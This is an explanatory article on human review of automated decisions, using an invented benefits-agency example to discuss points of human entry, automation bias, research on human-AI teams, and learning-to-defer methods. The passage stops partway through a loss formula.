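# Human review of AI decisions and the right of affected people to challenge and correct them

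## Where a person can enter an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines by supplying a score or recommendation. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public agencies to decide benefit claims, employers to screen job applications, hospitals to rank patients for treatment, and online platforms to close accounts. Some systems use machine learning, in which a model derives its rules from past cases, while others apply rules that programmers wrote. The affected person, whom the decision is about, is usually not the system's user. For example, a caseworker or loan officer uses the system, and the claimant or borrower gets the decision in a letter.

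Lawmakers and organisations often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring that a person take part. These arrangements vary a good deal in what the person does, when they do it, at whose request, and what kinds of mistake they can catch.

### From application to outcome

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications for income support. One applicant is a woman whose cleaning job ended two months ago and who declares that she has no income. The system adds data from other records, including a tax record that still shows her wages. A model then uses all the data to produce a score, which estimates the probability that she meets the rules for the benefit. Her score is 0.44. The agency has set a threshold of 0.5, and the system grants applications that score at or above it and refuses the rest, including hers. A letter goes out, and at the end of the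 month she has no money for the rent.

Here the error was in the data, but it could have occurred at any step. A model can give too much weight to an accurate record, and managers can set the threshold badly. Where the error occurs also affects how easily someone can catch it later. An officer who sees only the figure 0.44 cannot tell that the job has ended.

A wrongful refusal denies the benefit to someone who is eligible, and a wrongful grant gives it to someone who is not. The agency's system refuses 3,000 applications, 600 of them wrongly, and grants 7,000, 400 of them wrongly. It makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, so it is right nine times in ten. But it wrongly refuses one in twelve of the 7,200 eligible applicants (the 6,600 who rightly received the benefit and the 600 who wrongly did not), and one in five of its refusals is wrong. A real agency would have to re-examine cases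 to estimate these error figures.

The agency could try to help the 600 by lowering the threshold. Suppose 500 applications, including the cleaner's, are just below 0.5, and 200 of them come from eligible people. Lowering the threshold enough to grant all 500 would cut wrongful refusals from 600 to 400 but raise wrongful grants from 400 to 700. Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect. If 300 of the 500 applications just above 0.5 come from eligible people, refusing all 500 would cut wrongful grants from 400 to 200 but raise wrongful refusals from 600 to 900. Either change would bring the total to 1,100 errors, compared with 1,000 at the present threshold.

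Fewer errors do not always mean less harm. Suppose the agency regards a wrongful refusal as *c* times as bad as a wrongful grant. For an applicant whose probability of being eligible is *p*, refusing carries an expected harm of *c* × *p* and granting an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so granting is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold should therefore be 0.5 when *c* = 1 and one third when *c* = 2. With *c* = 2, the present arrangement causes 2 × 600 + 400 = 1,600 units of harm, while the lower threshold above causes 2 × 400 + 700 = 1,500, even though it produces more errors. All of this assumes that the score is a trustworthy probability. Choosing *c* also requires a judgement about people's lives and public money that data cannot settle.

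Moving the threshold only changes which scores fall above it, so it cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a corrected record, a better model, or a person who finds out a fact that the system did not have. For example, an officer could telephone the cleaner's former employer or ask the cleaner for her letter of dismissal, which she has kept.

### Four points of entry

The earliest a person can enter an individual case is before the decision takes effect. Under direct human input, an officer approves, changes or makes all 10,000 decisions, and could in principle catch all 1,000 errors before they hurt anyone. But at ten minutes a case, this would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the agency presumably bought the system to avoid that labour.

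A cheaper arrangement is deferral, in which the system hands some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example similar to the cleaner's. A system that checks eligibility for welfare should identify complex or unclear cases, such as income records that conflict with the income declared, and pass them to a person. But the EDPS says it is a common mistake to assume that systems will do this. A system may register high uncertainty and still decide the case itself, unless its designers have built an explicit mechanism for handing it over. Deferral also does not correct errors in the cases that the system doesn't hand over.

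The other two points come after the decision. In ex post expert review, the organisation has qualified staff examine past decisions, for instance a monthly sample. They can find wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals, and they may notice a pattern, such as stale tax records, that they would miss in a single file. An appeal is a review that the affected person starts. People who wrongly received a benefit have little reason to appeal, so appeals can uncover at most the 600 wrongful refusals, and only those that applicants contest.

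| Point of entry | Who starts the review | Errors within reach in the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Before every decision takes effect (direct human input) | The organisation, as routine | All 1,000, before they do harm |
| In selected cases (deferral) | The system, by a rule the organisation sets | Those in the cases handed over, before they do harm |
| Afterwards, on the organisation's initiative (ex post expert review) | The organisation | Both kinds, within the cases that staff examine |
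| Afterwards, at the affected person's request (appeal) | The affected person | Wrongful refusals that applicants contest, 600 at most |

At each point the reviewer may override the system (replace its output with a different decision). The entries in the last column are upper limits, and a reviewer who is rushed or trusts the system too much will fall well short of them.

The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. This is a strong reason to prefer the first two points where a mistake would be hard to undo. The reason is weaker where the applicant has the missing fact, because applicants often learn that something has gone wrong only when the refusal arrives. An organisation can also combine the points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering oversight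 according to the stakes, with individual approval reserved for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

People also shape automated decisions long before anyone applies. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that humans design the system, select the data, frame the question it answers, carry out its conclusions and evaluate it afterwards. At the benefits agency, somebody decided to count the tax record and to set the cutoff at 0.5. These choices affect all 10,000 applicants and may well matter more than anything an officer does later, but they do not give the cleaner anyone who will look at her own case.

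### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. In the most common version, a person *in* the loop approves each decision, and a person *on* the loop watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This third kind of review can handle large volumes of decisions but, as the same text notes, it detects harm to individuals late.

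Authors differ on when a person is in, on or off the loop. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. In their example, if a company's algorithm scans job applicants' CVs and video interviews and rejects candidates with no human review or oversight, people are off the loop. If somebody can intervene in an individual decision, there is a human in the loop, however well or badly that person does the task. The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes people who have no part in the particular decision, such as the system's designers, but it still includes some people whom others would place on the loop.

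Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the cases by the person's causal role in the decision. In their terms, a human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no effective decision without this person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process would produce a decision anyway, but the person can prevent, modify or override it. An officer who must sign every refusal before it goes out is therefore in the loop, even if the signing has become mechanical. A supervisor who may halt a refusal but need not do anything is on the loop. This is the clearer of the two distinctions because it depends on how the process runs and requires no guess about how hard anyone is thinking.

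The EDPS warns that an officer's signature does not necessarily stop a decision from being automated. If the officer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect an automated one. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken a somewhat similar position. Baum and Laux note that, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

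In its broadest sense, "human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person helps reach or change an automated decision, so it includes all four points of entry. Neither this sense nor the narrower definitions specify who may start a review. Baum and Laux ask whether a person's intervention could change the output, regardless of what prompted it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their scheme to tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. It classes the tutors as on the loop, with the correction coming later. The classification would be the same whether a tutor opened a record on a schedule or because a student had complained. Crootof and colleagues come closer to addressing who may start a review when they accept that a system with immediate human review before a decision is implemented, a form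 of individual contestation, is "arguably" a human-in-the-loop system. An appeal heard two months after a refusal would not fit that description.

Who starts the review matters most to the cleaner. If the agency re-examines one refusal in twenty, chosen at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of a second look, and her letter of dismissal doesn't raise that chance because nobody has asked her for it. If she can appeal, her request starts the review and she submits her evidence with it. The agency could truthfully say it has a human in the loop in both cases.

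### Where the principle came from

The idea that a person should be involved when computers make decisions about people's lives is older than current AI. France legislated on it in 1978. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, a report from the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes that law as an unconditional ban on automated decision-making. The law also gave citizens the right to see and modify their personal data, and it required companies and the government to obtain authorisation before building databases of people. However, a parliamentary review in 2011 found that over a quarter of police databases had never had legal authorisation.

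The European Community adopted a milder form of the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people what Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls a qualified right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is its successor. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, examines the role of dignity in this body of law. An objection based on dignity does not depend on the error rate, so it would apply to the 9,000 decisions that the benefits agency got right as much as to the 1,000 it got wrong.

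Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator as unreliable still leave that operator an arbitrary set of tasks they cannot work out how to automate, along with monitoring the automatic system. Even highly motivated people, she noted, cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And where a computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

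The EDPS quotes that passage four decades later in its discussion of decisions about people, but the parallel is only partial. A caseworker has more time to review a refused application than an operator has to respond to a failing reactor, and can check whether a wage record is true without redoing the model's calculations. The applicant also knows her own circumstances and has a strong reason to report a mistake, and no one in Bainbridge's plant was in that position.

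By 2020 human control had become a standard item in statements of AI ethics. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies and grouped their contents under eight themes, including "human control of technology". Governments were also writing human oversight or involvement into policy, and Crootof and colleagues, citing a survey by Ben Green, put the number of government policies that require it at over forty.

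Fjeld and colleagues' theme of human control includes human review of automated decisions, which they understood as review at the request of the people affected, and the ability to opt out of automated decisions altogether. It also has a general category for documents that called for human control without specifying its form. They placed the ability to appeal and the provision of a remedy for wrong decisions under a different theme, accountability. The two themes overlap, since an appeal consists mostly of a review on request. Still, a document could qualify under human control by asking that people remain in charge of AI, without giving a rejected applicant any way to reopen the case or claim the money they had missed.

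## People who approve or override each decision

Under direct human input, the benefits agency sends no letter until an officer has dealt with the case. The officer usually sees the system's score and recommendation first, then reads the application and records, and then approves or overrides the recommendation. The agency could instead have officers decide before seeing the recommendation, give them only the power to block a decision, or show them recommendations in only some cases. Under all of these arrangements, officers will correct some of the system's mistakes and change some of its correct outputs to wrong ones.

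### The arithmetic of approval

The number of errors that remain depends on how often officers do each of these things:

Errors after review = wrong outputs × (1 − share caught) + right outputs × share wrongly overridden

The agency's system produces 1,000 wrong outputs and 9,000 right ones. Suppose officers catch 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and wrongly override 5 per cent of the right ones. They correct 400 errors and make 450 new ones, which leaves 1,050 errors, compared with 1,000 without review. If they wrongly override only 3 per cent of the right outputs, they make 270 new errors, which leaves 870.

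A small share of wrongful overrides does this much damage because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Officers who catch 40 per cent of the errors reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly override less than 4.4 per cent of the right outputs. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate. If only 200 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, officers who caught 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrode 3 per cent of the right outputs would correct 80 errors and make 294, raising the total from 200 to 414.

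The agency can check whether its officers' review reduces errors by re-examining only a sample of overridden cases, without knowing the system's error rate. An officer can only grant or refuse, so every override either corrects an error or creates one, and review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. If officers wrongly override 5 per cent of correct outputs, 47 per cent of their 850 overrides are right, so review adds errors. If they wrongly override 3 per cent, 60 per cent of their 670 overrides are right, so review reduces errors.

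The total also does not show whom the errors affect. The table assumes that officers catch the same share of wrongful refusals as of wrongful grants, and its last column counts a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful grant.

| What officers review (share caught, share wrongly overridden) | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
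| Every case (40%, 5%) | 690 | 360 | 1,050 | 1,740 |
| Every case (40%, 3%) | 558 | 312 | 870 | 1,428 |
| Refusals only (40%, 5%) | 360 | 520 | 880 | 1,240 |
| Grants only (40%, 5%) | 930 | 240 | 1,170 | 2,100 |

When officers review every case and wrongly override 5 per cent of the system's correct decisions, they deny the benefit to 330 eligible people whom the system would have paid. Officers do much better if they review only the refusals. One refusal in five is wrong, compared with about one grant in eighteen, so an officer is far more likely to be right when overriding a refusal than when overriding a grant. At ten minutes a case, reviewing only the refusals takes 500 hours, while reviewing every case takes nearly 1,700.

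### Pooled evidence on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized difference. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. However, in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

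Both findings can be true of the same office. The system probably helps officers who would otherwise decide without it, but adding officers may make decisions worse if the agency could lawfully let the system decide alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits officer does. Tasks where participants created something showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

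The 2024 review also split the results by whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which other researchers used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People therefore changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right in every 100 hotel reviews, while in every 100 bird pictures they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled.

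Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but it gives the agency a reason to test unaided officers and the system on the same files before deciding what the officers should do. Ability also varies within a profession. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

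These averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular office. In both reviews, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The pooled experiments measured speed, accuracy and creative quality, in participants who ranged from doctors to people doing small paid tasks online. The −0.35 average comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The 2026 review excluded simple predictive models, so it would not cover a benefits score like the agency's. The 2024 review is closer to that case, although it warns that laboratory arrangements may not resemble those in workplaces.

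Another weakness of AutoAnalysis is that AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. But two AI agents can make the same mistake, and Vaccaro and colleagues want larger independent audits. The 2024 review drew on almost entirely different studies and produced similar results, which is reassuring.

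### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong, lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

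By that standard, the benefits officers who catch 40 per cent of errors are not unusually careless. But the experimenters simulated the AI and made it wrong in almost a third of the later cases, so the figures show how people can respond to bad advice, not how often it misleads them at work.

Training does not appear to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who had received AI training could choose whether to consult an LLM. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter and so a weak source for the results, physicians given advice with errors planted in three of six cases averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those given error-free advice. Because both groups had the AI, this comparison does not show whether physicians would have done better without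 it.

Willingness to follow a machine's advice also helps people when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this.

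Evidence from real consultations is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. This is evidence against doctors copying the assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors already thought, so the result does not show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

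Automation bias is also hard to establish where people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a person overseeing a hiring system. The provider may have built in a statistical measure of fairness, but the overseer has to consider discrimination law, which relies more on context and judgement. An overseer who accepts a disputed recommendation may have deferred to the system or simply agreed with it. The approval arithmetic has the same limitation, because it requires someone to judge which outputs were wrong.

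The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, typically after seeing it make a mistake. It raises the share of correct decisions that they override. An officer who discovers that the system refused the cleaner because of an old tax record may start to doubt every refusal, although four in five are right.

People can also fail to benefit from a good system without distrusting it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to an LLM improved physicians' reasoning about written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for physicians with the LLM and 74 per cent for those without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. One explanation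 is that the physicians did not know how to question the LLM effectively, in which case they would need a better interface rather than more trust.

### Who judges first

Reviewers usually see the AI's assessment before making their own judgement, which may encourage automation bias through anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first figure one sees. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people should make their own judgement first. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw an AI assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment. The AI was fictitious, and its assessment of the third case contradicted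 the testimony.

In that third case, 66 per cent of the people who judged first gave the right rating before seeing the wrong assessment, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who judged first had seen the assessment and confirmed or changed their rating. In the end, 43 per cent of them had the right answer, against 34 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, and 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 chose "medium", so the bad advice mostly made people less sure of what the testimony showed.

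The second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, produced the same result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave better ratings before they saw its advice. After they saw it, 31 per cent got all three cases right, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the advice first. The participants were laypeople and the testimony was deliberately one-sided. Professionals may respond differently, although the participants' difficulty with such clear cases is not encouraging. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, was more favourable to judging first. People predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

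*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians scored higher with an AI's help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its view before or after theirs. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with an LLM that the researchers had set up to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on both. They averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders, but clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

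The two studies do not conflict, because Agudo and colleagues looked mainly at what happens when the machine is wrong, and the AI in the clinical trial was usually right. Seeing good advice early can improve a decision. Even in that trial, though, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases after the AI's second opinion.

In the clinical trial, the AI's independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of a sample of cases when the AI went first, and in 48 per cent when the clinician went first and entered those diagnoses. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the clinician. An AI that repeats a clinician's diagnosis gives false reassurance if the diagnosis is wrong. The risk arises wherever a system receives the person's opinion before completing its own analysis, as in *Clinician input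 steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), whose system lets an inexperienced clinician upload an assessment before the analysis starts. The benefits agency could avoid this by finalising the model's score before the officer enters anything.

When the person judges first, there is at least a record of what they thought. Agudo and colleagues propose that the human judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settle any disagreement. If the benefits officers' first judgements differed from the system's in the 850 cases from the earlier calculation, a third reader would have to examine those files. At ten minutes each, this would add about 140 hours to the original review.

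### Oversight of discriminatory advice

Governments often want people to check automated decisions because the system may discriminate. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how such checks affect discrimination, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI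 which kind of model they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias. Knowing that the advice was discriminatory did not make people discount it.

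Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the advice, but it still changed which groups they favoured, so a low rate of agreement with the machine does not prove that reviewers are filtering out its biases.

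The payments may have affected the outcome. Professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well, which gave them a financial reason to follow a discriminatory model that predicted performance. Many workplaces have similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews the participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The monitoring and data would let an organisation see a pattern that no officer could detect in a single pair of applicants.

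### Vetoes and selective advice

An officer with only a veto can stop a decision but cannot replace it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people must be able to veto AI decisions, and treats rejection as the lowest of several levels of intervention. At the next level, a person changes the decision in the current case, and above that, the data, thresholds or rules the system applies to that case. Herrmann regards all these interventions as exceptions and thinks a system that needs them constantly should be replaced or reconfigured.

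Herrmann's argument is conceptual and does not measure how well a veto works, but in the benefits example the number of errors depends on which decisions the officer can veto. A veto over refusals leaves 880 errors if the agency pays whenever a refusal is blocked. A veto over grants, which an agency worried about fraud might prefer, leaves 1,170. The agency must also decide what happens after a veto. If the cleaner's case goes back into a queue until new information arrives, she doesn't receive a refusal letter but still has no money for the rent.

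A veto also changes what happens when an officer runs out of time, because decisions the officer hasn't read take effect, including any wrong ones, instead of waiting for approval. Designers of AI agents that ask permission before acting must also decide whether the agent should go ahead if nobody replies.

The other variant, unlike deferral, keeps the officer in charge of every case but shows the machine's advice only in some of them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, give a rule for choosing the cases:

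Value of showing the advice = expected error without it − expected error with it

Suppose officers wrongly decide 20 per cent of applications from former employees without the system's advice and 12 per cent with it. Showing the advice reduces their error rate by eight percentage points. For self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, officers might be wrong 15 per cent of the time without advice and 22 per cent with it, so the agency should hide it in those cases. If advice is costly to produce, the best policy is to show it where it reduces errors most.

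The value of showing advice is difficult to measure because the same officer cannot decide the same case afresh both with and without it. Giacchetta and colleagues use data in which different people decide each case under the two conditions, and train models to estimate the error in each. Their policy uses these estimates to choose when to show advice. Poor estimates can make the policy worse than never showing advice, though they prove a limit on how much worse. On benchmark datasets, showing advice selectively worked better than always or never showing it. In two studies with people, teams could do better when the policy chose when to show advice than when participants requested it themselves. The advantage varied with the task, possibly because people were less inclined to follow advice they had not asked for.

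### Broken-leg cases

The best argument for letting a person override an accurate system comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. The formula may be excellent on average, but it lacks a fact that, like the cleaner's lost job, settles the case.

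Reviewers can persuade themselves that almost any case is special. An officer may think an applicant is unreliable, or that an income is too low to live on, even though the model has already used the same information. In Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews, professionals believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's specific situation and softer qualities. But they also complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out, which means they had little basis for their confidence.

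An agency could require officers to name and confirm a fact missing from the system's data before they override its output. Suppose out-of-date records cause 300 of the 1,000 errors, and officers working under this rule correct 250 of those 300 but wrongly override 45 right outputs. The total number of errors falls to 795. These officers catch only a quarter of the original errors, but they leave fewer errors in total than the officers who caught 40 per cent and wrongly overrode 3 per cent.

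In the cleaner's case, the officer could use Herrmann's higher level of intervention by changing her recorded income to zero and having the model score her again. The officer supplies the fact, and the model still weighs it against everything else. This works only if the model has a field for that fact. It may have none for a partner who controls all the household's money, in which case the officer has to decide the case directly.

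Cases without a single decisive fact are harder to judge. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but that advantage shrank or disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. Those who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment, as rated by an expert panel, 56.3 per cent of the time. They would have done so 31.8 per cent of the time if they had always followed the AI.

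The physicians clearly did better than the poor advice they received, but having AI advice did not clearly improve their decisions. They chose optimally 47.1 per cent of the time without AI and 56.3 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often, whether the advice was good or bad. They seem to have done better than the poor advice because they tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one instead. A few said that the AI made them think harder, including one who felt "like someone else was watching over me". Physicians who received only a list of treatments to avoid did worse than those who received a single recommendation, which casts some doubt on the idea that less directive advice protects independent judgement.

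A benefits officer can only grant or refuse a claim, while a physician can choose a similar treatment instead. The physicians also worked from written cases without examining patients, so the experiment tested their reasoning more than their access to facts the AI lacked. An officer with ten minutes per case may not have time to look for such facts.

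## Models that predict when a person should decide

Under direct human input, officers at the benefits agency spend most of their time on cases that the system already decides correctly. Deferral saves much of that time, but its value depends on how the system chooses which cases to hand over. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, covers two families of methods. In learning to reject, a system declines to decide when it is unsure, while in learning to defer, it also considers who will decide instead.

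### Chow's rule

The older family goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters in the 1950s and published a general rule in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the loss behind the rule. The loss is a fixed amount *c* if the system refers a case to a person, 1 if it decides the case wrongly, and 0 if it decides correctly. (This *c* is not the harm ratio in the threshold calculation.) If the system's most likely answer has probability *p*, deciding has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so referral has the lower average loss whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*.

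With two possible answers, the rule refers cases whose scores fall in a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *c* = 0.2 as its example. With that value, the benefits agency would grant applications that score above 0.8, refuse those below 0.2 and refer the rest to an officer. The cleaner's score of 0.44 makes refusal the more likely answer, but with a probability of only 0.56, so her case would be referred. If *c* were 0.5 or more, the system would never need to refer a case, because one of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

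The weakness of the rule is that *c* is the same for every case. It has to cover both the officer's time and the chance that the officer is wrong. Suppose an officer's time on a case is worth 0.05 of an error, and officers are wrong 15 per cent of the time. Then *c* is 0.2. But officers may be wrong in only 5 per cent of cases they can settle by phoning an employer, and in 40 per cent of cases where several relatives share their money. The right values of *c* are then 0.10 and 0.45. If the model is 70 per cent sure of its answer in both kinds of case, Chow's rule refers both. The agency would do better to refer the employment cases and let the system decide the shared-money cases.

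### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method that takes the person's ability into account and called it learning to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing the problem. The rule that follows from it is:

Refer when the person's chance of being right on this case − the cost of asking > the model's chance of being right

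Madras and colleagues illustrate learning to defer with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident. They also prove that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

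They tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients. Real human decisions were hard to get, so they trained a second model to simulate the human and gave it one fact that the first model lacked. In one test they reversed 30 per cent of the simulated human's answers about younger defendants. This made it less accurate overall than the first model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, because the system had learned to refer older defendants more often and younger ones less often. Such a simple pattern of mistakes is easy to learn, so the test shows that the method can work but provides little evidence of how much an office would gain from it.

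### One loss for the model and the referral rule

An agency could build such a system in stages by training one model to decide cases and another to predict when officers are right, then comparing the two for each application. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* how this can go wrong. In their example, the person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained on everyone fits one line to both groups and separates the answers well in neither. If it left the larger group to the person, it could fit the smaller group well. The model therefore has to learn how to decide cases at the same time as it learns which ones to hand over.

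Mozannar and Sontag express this as a single loss to minimise. Let *x* be the information about a case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the person's answer. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it does not, and let *c*(*x*) be the cost of asking. With 1{…} equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the joint loss is the average over all cases of:

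1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*(*x*)) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1}
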